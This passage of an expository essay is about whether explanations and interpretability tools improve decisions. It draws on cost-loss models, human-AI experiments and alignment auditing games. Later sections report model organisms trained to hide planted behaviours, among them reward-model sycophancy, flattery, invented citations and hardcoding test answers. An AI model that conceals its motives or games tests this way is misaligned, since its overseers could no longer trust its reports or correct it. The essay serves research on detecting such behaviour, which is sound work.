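| *The AI on its own* | *87.0%* |

The heatmap shaded the ten words in the review with the largest weights in the classifier, but didn't show whether each word counted for or against the review. Lai and Tan also tested a random heatmap, which shaded ten words chosen at random. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with the verdict alone, and the random one by 0.07. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that the real heatmap was better.

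The random heatmap contained no information about how the classifier reached its verdict, so it was worthless as an explanation. It probably helped by making people more willing to follow the AI. Participants followed the verdict 78.7% of the time with a real heatmap and 73.4% with a random one. Lai and Tan found that both rates were significantly higher than with the verdict alone.

A rough calculation suggests that this willingness accounts for most of the gain. Suppose that participants follow a share t of the verdicts, and are no more likely to follow a right one than a wrong one. The AI is right 87% of the time, so their accuracy is

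0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

With t = 0.787, this gives 71.2%, only slightly below the 72.5% that participants with the real heatmap achieved. The heatmap may therefore have done little to help them tell when the AI was wrong. Lai and Tan's more detailed results also suggest this. These participants followed correct verdicts somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

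An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation therefore can't show that the explanation's quality helped. If Lai and Tan had not included the random version, the heatmap's gain of 0.10 would have counted as a success for an accurate explanation. Compared with the random version, showing the right words improved the result by about 0.03, and that gain could plausibly have been zero. Other details also increased trust whether or not they were true. Participants who read that the AI was only 50% accurate still did significantly better than those who saw its verdict with no statement about accuracy.

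The content of an explanation can still matter. The real heatmap led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the random one did. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an explanation designed to show where an AI prediction contains information that people's own decisions lack. In an online experiment, people made better decisions with this explanation and a standard SHAP explanation together than with the SHAP explanation alone or no explanation. This is some evidence that well-chosen content helps, but participants who saw both explanations also had more material to look at, which might itself have raised their trust.

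Interpretability researchers could use a similar control in experiments on auditors by giving some of them features or sentences from an unrelated activation. One of the earlier tests of natural-language autoencoders made a similar comparison, between the right explanation and an explanation of a different conversation.

### When people are as good as the AI

Following the AI more often helps when the AI is much more accurate than the person, as it was for deceptive reviews. An ideal agent could reach at least 87% accuracy on that task by copying every AI verdict, compared with 50% from the prior alone, so the theoretic value was at least 0.37. The heatmap provided 0.10 of that 0.37.

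*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations when people and an AI were about equally accurate. It lists earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone would have done better still. Its own experiment therefore used beer and book reviews on which the AI was 84% accurate. In pilot studies, unaided people were 87% accurate on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative. Every group that worked with the AI saw its verdict and confidence, and some groups also saw the words or sentences that supported the verdict, or the best evidence on both sides.

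In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the explanations added almost nothing. Even highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand made little difference. Unaided people were already right 87% of the time, so they could improve by at most 13 percentage points. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for the verdict slightly improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

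Increased trust in the AI can therefore explain why accuracy rose when the AI was far better than its users, and why gains and losses roughly cancelled out when it wasn't. A developer can't assume a tool that helped inexperienced auditors in an experiment will help experts who are already as good as the tool.

The ceilings that Guo and colleagues calculate for such studies are estimates. Every review is different, so an agent who had memorised the data would appear to be right every time. To avoid this, they sort similar reviews into groups, trying up to 100 groups, and let the ideal agent see only which group a review belongs to. They choose the grouping that works best without doing much worse on data held back for checking. But the participants read the full reviews and could have noticed things that the grouping discards, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, the ideal agent's score is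 not a strict upper limit on what people can do.

### An audit with a sparse autoencoder

Guo and colleagues applied the same method to an interpretability tool. They trained two transformers, the type of network that language models use, on comments from a public dataset, one on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the two models at random to continue the text. The auditor had to say whether the toxic model had written the continuation.

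They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, and the language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each feature after reading texts that activated it. Qwen3-14B also served as the auditor, standing in for human judges. Depending on the condition, the auditor saw the prompt and continuation either alone or with the one to five most important features.

The theoretic value stopped rising after three features. This must be the value of the information in the features alone, because the theoretic value of the whole task doesn't depend on the explanation. A designer could conclude that a fourth and fifth feature would take the auditor time to read without adding information. The behavioural gains were small, between 0.00 and 0.04 in accuracy.

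Even the upper figure is hard to attribute to the features. Only the instructions for the conditions with features began by telling Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst looking for a toxic model. That difference alone could have shifted a few verdicts. The audit also had no condition with random features, so we can't rule out an effect like that of the random heatmap.

Hullman argues that an experimenter must at least tell participants the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and the prior. The instructions to Qwen3-14B included neither the scoring rule nor the prior (the share of toxic models). A judge that assumes toxic models are rare, or that false accusations are heavily penalized, will reasonably flag fewer models and will appear to be making mistakes.

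The auditor also judged the model from a single continuation, whereas a real auditor could ask for hundreds and might recognise a model trained on toxic comments without any tool. The audit can't test Proposition 1 either, because the method for grouping the evidence ensures that the features of each case carry at least as much information as the explanation.

Finally, the utility was accuracy, which weighs both kinds of error equally and so suits only a developer with α = 0.5. If half the models are toxic, a gain of 0.04 in accuracy means that H − F has risen by 0.08, which can happen in several ways. The table shows what three of them would be worth to a more cautious developer, with α = 0.02 and a base rate of 5%, who follows the tool's verdicts.

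| Change in H | Change in F | Change in accuracy | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.08 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| 0 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| −0.10 | −0.18 | +0.04 | −0.08 |

The figures are invented, but they show that higher accuracy could leave this developer worse off. When the utility is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value at every decision threshold and reporting the lowest value. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the lowest value is always zero, because someone with a threshold of 0 or 1 takes the same action whatever the evidence. The method is more informative if the researcher limits it to thresholds that real developers might use.

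### Scientific understanding and later decisions

Many interpretability researchers would say they aren't trying to improve any particular decision. Hullman recalls a talk in which Chris Olah compared interpretability to the discovery of the microscope. The first people to use microscopes could not have listed the medical decisions their work would eventually improve. Much good science would look worthless if it were judged by its effect on the next decision.

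A defender of the framework can reply that this value is deferred to other decisions. An explanation that changes nothing about today's release may help the team choose a training method next year. In principle, the total is

total value = Σ_d n_d Δ_d

where d is a type of decision, n_d is how many times the explanation will inform that decision, and Δ_d is how much it improves the outcome each time. The value to science is then the part of the sum that comes from later decisions.

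This works well when someone can describe the later decision. Suppose a safety team expects to choose in three months between two ways of retraining a model, and thinks a new autoencoder will show which one removes deception. The team can list the states and actions, test the autoencoder on model organisms, and estimate the gain.

Researchers can also measure a gain in understanding without waiting for the decision. Any utility has an equivalent scoring rule that rewards people for reporting the probabilities they really believe. Hullman suggests asking auditors how likely a model is to have learned from toxic data, as well as whether they would flag the model. If an explanation improves their probabilities but not their verdicts, they have learned something they aren't yet using. But the researcher still has to choose the question in advance.

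The reply is weaker for discoveries that nobody was looking for. Natural-language autoencoders led Anthropic's researchers to the training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. The researchers could then correct that data, an option they might not have listed beforehand. A reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised a different case, in which an AI counsellor correctly advises a student that she would probably regret studying physics. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has then changed what the student cares about, so her original utility no longer measures whether it helped. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover misspecified decision problems.

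Guo and colleagues also accept that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up. Hidden flaws in a new kind of AI model may pose the same problem. The ideal agent needs to know how often each reading occurs with each flaw, and nobody can calculate that frequency for a flaw that has never occurred.

One alternative is to measure understanding without reference to any decision. Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data. Its advantage is that nobody has to specify a task, but they acknowledge that this also prevents it from showing whether the structure matters for a particular task.

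Another approach is to judge explanations by how much they advance the whole field. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) recommend this for research on puzzling behaviour in neural networks, in *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. This is reasonable for choosing research projects, but progress in a field is much harder to measure than a change in an auditor's accuracy.

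An explanation can also be less useful to science than it seems. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) considers scientists who train a model to predict a natural phenomenon and then explain the model to understand the phenomenon. Even if the predictions are right and the explanation matches the model, the model may work differently from nature. The explanation can suggest hypotheses, but scientists need outside evidence to confirm them. Safety researchers mostly avoid this problem because the model is what they want to understand, but they face it when they use a small model organism to draw conclusions about a larger model.

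The deferred-value reply is too loose when nobody can say which later decisions the explanation will inform. The numbers n_d and Δ_d are then guesses, and anyone can make the total as large as they like by imagining more future decisions. The claim that an autoencoder will "help with alignment eventually" may well be true, but no experiment could provide evidence against it, and someone could make the same claim about a random heatmap.

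## How the decision-maker's response changes the value

A tool's behavioural value, which Guo and colleagues define as its effect on real decisions, depends on how people respond to its output. They may ignore the tool because it has raised too many false alarms, or learn the wrong lesson from a few bad experiences. They may also count the same evidence twice, or stop looking for their own.

### False alarms and compliance

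In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that the villagers stay home when a wolf finally comes. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, treat this as a cost-loss problem. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep), so α is 0.1. By the usual rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his warnings might then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two thirds of the warnings had been false. This share is the false alarm ratio, not F, although Roulston and Smith call it the false alarm rate.

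Their model adds a compliance rate, q, which is the probability that people act on a warning. Let w be the probability above which the forecaster issues one. In units of L, the average expense is p when there is no warning and qα + (1 − q)p when there is. If the forecasts are reliable and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average over all occasions is

J = 1/2 + q[α(1 − w) − (1 − w²)/2]

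The 1/2 is the expense if nobody ever responds. The first term in the brackets is the cost of responding to every warning, and the second is the loss those responses prevent. A constant q changes the size of the saving but not the best threshold, which is still w = α.

People may comply more, however, when fewer warnings are false, and a higher threshold produces fewer false warnings. Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption is that q = w. The expense is then

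J = 1/2 + αw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 3w²/2 − 2αw + α − 1/2 = 0, and the solution that minimises the expense is

w* = [2α + √(4α² − 6α + 3)] / 3

When α is close to zero, the best threshold is about 0.58, whereas the standard model would put it close to zero. For the villagers, with α = 0.1, it is 0.59. The table applies the formulas to their $600 loss.

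| Policy | Warnings that are false | Compliance | Average expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | – | $300 |
| Warn above 10%, full compliance | 45% | 100% | $57 |
| Warn above 10%, q = w | 45% | 10% | $276 |
| Warn above 59%, q = w | 21% | 59% | $199 |

Raising the threshold cuts the expense by 28%, although the boy now says nothing when the chance of a wolf is 50%. Even so, the warnings deliver only about two fifths of the saving from full compliance, which Roulston and Smith measure against villagers who never respond. In the model, the wolf comes half the time, so villagers who guarded the flock every time would pay only $60, much less than those who respond to only some of the boy's warnings.

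To model rarer events, Roulston and Smith make confident forecasts less common and vary how quickly compliance falls. With α = 0.01, the best threshold can be around 0.30, and using it can cut the expense by more than half. The gain is largest when confident forecasts are common and users are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. Very intolerant users respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come when the event is rare, so changing the threshold reduces their expense by less than 5%. The UK's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings. In this model, poor compliance might justify such a high threshold only if the public were very intolerant of false alarms, in which case using it would save little.

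The relation between q and w is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith admit that it is poorly understood. Whether someone evacuates may also depend on what their neighbours do.

Compliance can change which of two tools is better. Suppose a release team acts on a tool's flags only as often as past flags have been right, and the flags it overrides are a random selection. The team then acts on 30% of flags from the invented Tool A and 72% of those from Tool B. With α = 0.05, V falls from 0.70 to 0.21 for Tool A and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Tool B. Although Tool A is better under full compliance, a developer should prefer Tool B for this team or find a way to get the team to act on more of Tool A's flags.

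### Learning from experience

The ideal user in the cost-loss model knows exactly how reliable a forecast is. Millner (2009), in *What is the true value of forecasts?*, replaces this user with one who learns according to the psychological theory of reinforcement, repeating choices that have turned out well and dropping those that haven't. In a cost-loss decision, this behaviour lowers relative economic value by what Millner calls a behavioural adjustment factor, which depends on the user's cost-loss ratio and the forecast's skill.

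For example, someone who follows a signal on a random share f of occasions and relies on the base rate otherwise achieves a value of f × V. The builder, who could get 0.50 from the year of rain forecasts, would get 0.40 by following them 80% of the time.

Millner found that learning users' losses exceed ideal users' losses by the most at intermediate cost-loss ratios and intermediate skill. A plausible reason is that a very poor forecast is worth little even to an ideal user, so learners lose little by ignoring it, while a very good one is right so often that people soon learn to follow it. A forecast of intermediate skill is worth following but is wrong often enough to put people off. Users with extreme ratios have little to gain from most forecasts, so they lose little by misusing them. The value curve therefore most overstates the benefit to learners when both ratio and skill are intermediate.

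Release decisions are a bad setting for this kind of learning. A developer with α = 0.05 should hold back every model that Tool A flags. But a team that released flagged models anyway would see no problem 70% of the time, and more often if some flaws stayed hidden. After a few such releases, the team could easily conclude that the flags meant nothing. Practice on model organisms would give faster and more reliable feedback, provided the tool performed about as well on real models.

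### Counting the same evidence twice

Two independent signals can be worth much more together than apart. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to about 83%. If a doctor would treat only when the probability is above 50%, neither signal is useful alone because it wouldn't change the decision.

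The calculation is valid only if the doctor and the AI make their errors independently. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating signals as independent when they share evidence or a source of error. An auditor might make this mistake with an internal readout and a behavioural test that both use the same staged conversations. Both would miss a flaw that appears only in real use, and an odd but innocent prompt could cause a false alarm in both.

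In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 models are flawed, and the readout and the test each have H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, the same as Tool A. The two results agree more often than independent results would because of the shared conversations.

| Result | Flawed models | Harmless models | Chance of a flaw, assuming independence | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 35 | 57 | 77% | 38% |
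| One flags | 10 | 76 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Neither flags | 5 | 817 | 0.26% | 0.61% |

The auditor overestimates the chance of a flaw after two flags and underestimates it after two clean results. The second error is more dangerous for the cautious developer with α = 0.005, whose limit for releasing a model is a 0.5% chance of a flaw. With the readout alone, as with Tool A, this developer correctly holds every model. After adding the behavioural test and assuming independence, the developer releases the 822 models with two clean results. Five of these are flawed, and releasing them does as much damage as 1,000 holds. The developer is therefore worse off, having avoided only 822 holds, even though the extra test is informative.

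*A Bayesian Framework* works out when this happens for estimates of a quantity, such as how severe a flaw is. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the human's information and τ_A that of the AI's signal. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. Someone who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

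1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term would be the whole error if the signals were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that the AI always helps when λ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

Weak signals that mostly repeat what people already know are therefore the harmful ones. For example, when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, the human's error rises from 0.500 alone to 0.528 with the AI. Someone who allowed for the overlap would have reduced the error only to 0.493, so there was little to gain.

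According to the paper, λ will probably stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as they draw on the same kinds of evidence. By this argument, a better readout of the same staged conversations would still overlap heavily with the behavioural test. An auditor would gain more from a readout designed to detect what the test misses. The model doesn't show how common the mistake is among auditors, though the paper cites experiments in which people, including radiologists working with AI predictions, neglected correlations.

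### Investigating less

Even people who interpret a signal perfectly can make worse decisions after seeing it, if they stop investigating as a result. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who sees an AI signal, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. Gathering information takes effort, and the more it reduces uncertainty, the more effort it takes. The person maximises the payoff from the decision minus this effort. Chen and colleagues judge the outcome by the payoff alone, which they call gross utility, because other people often see the decision but not the effort behind it.

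One of their examples has three possible states and three actions, with these payoffs:

| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 6 | 3 | −12 |
| State 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| State 3 | −12 | 3 | 6 |

Action 2 is a safe default, a little like releasing a model with restrictions. Each of the other two actions gives a better result in the state it suits but a disastrous one in the opposite state. At the start, the probabilities of the three states are about 20%, 9% and 70%.

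Without AI advice, the person investigates enough to choose between Actions 1 and 3 and never takes the safe action. The average payoff is 5.36, close to the 5.72 possible with perfect knowledge. When an AI advises the person, it gives one of two messages, each half the time. One raises the probability of State 3 to 94%, and the person nearly always takes Action 3 after little further checking. The other lowers it to 46%, with State 1 at 39%, and the person takes the safe action about 91% of the time. With the advice, the average payoff falls to 4.42.

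The signal itself is useful, since someone who couldn't investigate would average 3 without it and 4.22 with it. The payoff from the decision falls because the person relies on the signal instead of investigating more thoroughly. They are still better off, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the 0.94 they lose on the decision. An auditor could rationally make the same trade, but if it leads to a harmful release, the loss may fall on people who didn't benefit from the saved effort.

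Chen and colleagues prove that making a harmful signal more informative can first lower the payoff and then raise it. The payoff falls when the added information discourages people from investigating, and rises once the signal is informative enough that they don't need to. They also prove that making advice easier to interpret can lower the payoff, because people may ignore advice that is hard to interpret and investigate for themselves. This possibility matters for tools that turn activations into readable prose, although the proof doesn't show how often it happens.

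With only two possible states, a signal can't lower the payoff in this way, whatever the actions and payoffs. An auditor deciding only whether a model is flawed or harmless therefore avoids this problem, provided the auditor is as rational as assumed. The guarantee doesn't extend to a developer who must also work out which kind of flaw a model has. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests and checks as well as final decisions, so that organisations can notice when advice is replacing those tests and checks.

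### Whether explanations helped in experiments

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size compares the performance of people using an AI with a baseline, and one experiment can supply several. It is measured as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

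Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The paper reports separate averages for comparisons with and without explanations.

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
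|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

The table mostly compares different experiments, so it can't show that adding an explanation to a given task would have no effect. For example, researchers may have added explanations more often to tasks on which people struggle. Results also varied widely around the averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice about something other than itself.

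The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

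*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations with explanations but no such feedback did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. That estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments varied feedback directly. The reanalysis also counts 172 effect sizes with explanations where the original counts 142, so the two sets of averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, we would expect this pattern if people need to learn when to trust an explanation, and release decisions rarely provide such feedback.

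Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help people outperform the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with explanations written to persuade.

Another option is to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and another person breaks ties. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where unaided people, including the tie-breakers, did little better than chance.

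## Tests of whether interpretability tools help auditors

The experiments on hotel reviews and bird photographs tested AI advice about outside matters, but an auditor of AI models has to judge the model itself. To find out whether a tool helps with this, researchers usually run an auditing game, in which an auditor receives a model organism and has to name its planted flaw. The tool's uplift is

uplift = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

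where the auditor is the same in both cases. This is the behavioural value from Guo and colleagues' framework, with a utility of 1 for naming the flaw and 0 for anything else.

Much of this work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about an academic study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a harmful dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor had to work out that a single motive, pleasing the reward model, lay behind the odd behaviour.

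Three of four human teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to show what any one tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can repeat the game without remembering the answer. It found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But the agents won with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

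### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the game from one target to 56. They chose 14 behaviours to plant, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each one, they trained some models on sample conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, half of them more thoroughly than the rest.

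The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could always chat with the target. After a fixed amount of investigation, it submitted ten predictions and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each target and tool, or 896 times per tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
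| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control over how replies begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tools were better ways of questioning the target. In raw text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format. The helper model wrote many varied inputs for the target and returned all the results. Only honesty steering involves the target's internals, adding a vector to its activations to make its answers more honest.

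The average results for the five tools with access to activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. These tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows the words an activation would lead the model to predict.

| Training of the target | Average change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Documents, less thorough concealment | +6.7 |
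| Conversations, less thorough concealment | +0.9 |
| Documents, more thorough concealment | −3.5 |
| Conversations, more thorough concealment | −3.8 |

The first row shows a rise from 40.2% to 46.9%, and the second a rise from 33.5% to 34.4%. A developer looking for an unknown flaw can't tell which row it belongs to. Each row covers 14 targets, so the average change over all 56 is almost exactly zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm, and the other four tools gain an average of about 3 points. On the hardest group of targets, in the last row, 9 of the 12 tools tested did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

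Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they clearly seemed to help in one case. A target trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. If the tool had no effect, a gain this large on a given target would occur less than 1% of the time, but the researchers had 56 targets to choose an example from. The fact that the features led the agent to its questions is better evidence that the tool helped. Other tools did even better on the same target, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 for raw text completion with a helper model.

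### From a tool's output to an auditor's verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. In one test, they put a tool's outputs into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses. In another, they asked a judge that knew the planted behaviour whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the investigating agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

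Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could choose how a reply began, they often picked words the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper model improved results largely by doing this work for the agent.

A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. They found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. In Chen, Lin and Huang's model, advice could also crowd out investigation, but their rational investigator gained by saving effort, while the agent here may have judged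 badly. Honesty steering distracted the agent differently, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false confessions.

An agent may see relevant evidence and still not work out what it means. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. Agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily see that the feature is relevant, so a test that relies on such a judge will overstate how much the tool helps an auditor who doesn't know.

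All three problems depend partly on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and that more work on presenting the tools' outputs would probably improve the results.

### What else the auditor can see

An auditor who can search the training data may not need to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by returning to the model whose objective was to please its reward model. They trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented study. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded only if it established in its report that the model had learned about its biases as a documented flaw of reward models.

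Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's text for the reply. The autoencoder could produce this phrase because it started as a copy of the target and so inherited the target's information about the study.

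The natural-language autoencoder did not help when the agent could search the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the autoencoder's text as almost a distraction from this strategy. The agent did worse when it could also search the data from later stages of training, although an ideal agent could have ignored the extra data and done just as well. It spent most of its searches on the later data, apparently treating those stages as the likely source of a flaw. In this condition, the autoencoder did raise the success rate.

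These results are good evidence that the autoencoder can recover something that the agent could not easily learn by talking to the target. They are weaker evidence about how often it would do so elsewhere:

- All the runs concern one model with one hidden motive.
- An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model produced text about specific biases but never about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
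- The researchers changed the grading rules they had taken over from Bricken and colleagues, to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.
- The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found. It mostly helped the agent connect them to a common cause.

The low-access condition may matter to developers as well as outsiders. A developer can usually search its own training data, but Anthropic argues that the data behind a real flaw might be extremely rare, or that the flaw might not come from any specific data.

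The target's own account of itself is another rival to an interpretability tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, argue that many tests don't check whether an auditor could have found the answer by simply asking the model. A tool may then get credit for what good questioning would have revealed. They call this the elicitation confounder, and prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

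0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

Here D is a set of examples of the model's decisions, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. A is the best possible accuracy in predicting a new decision from the items in brackets and the new input. I is the information that W adds about that decision for someone who already has D, V and the input. If D, V and the input already determine the decision, I is zero and the tool can't help. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 has the same logic.

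Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten facts. By design, some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a rule they weren't using. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its other decisions. When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

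The researchers' analysis suggests this is because the gradient scores tended to follow which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were present and their values. An auditor who reads that the model represents a car's colour still doesn't know whether colour affects the decision.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Real models also behave oddly without being trained to. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated pipeline called CHIVE to collect such behaviour for their test of predictions about altered prompts. The table gives the AUC for three predictors that judged whether the same 1,294 proposed changes would alter Gemma-3-27B's behaviour.

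| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini significantly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model and with different numbers of tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success, so the problem probably wasn't just that the predictors needed better instructions.

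The predictors did use the tools' output. In one early run, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. A predictor with only the transcript saw this and correctly thought it more likely than not (56%) that changing the default would change the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's text for the same words was about famous streamers. A predictor that read this text concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous name, and put the chance at 32%. In other cases the text corrected a wrong guess, and overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

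Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of uplift to missing causal information in the outputs. The text nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that a change would remove, but almost never connected them. Among 479 changes that did alter the behaviour, a judge model found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three (0.6%). Reading the text for every word of the transcript, instead of only the words the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were more common, but the predictor could already get almost all the information in them from the transcript. Similarly, in Pando, most tools picked up the facts given to the model but not which of them decided the answer.

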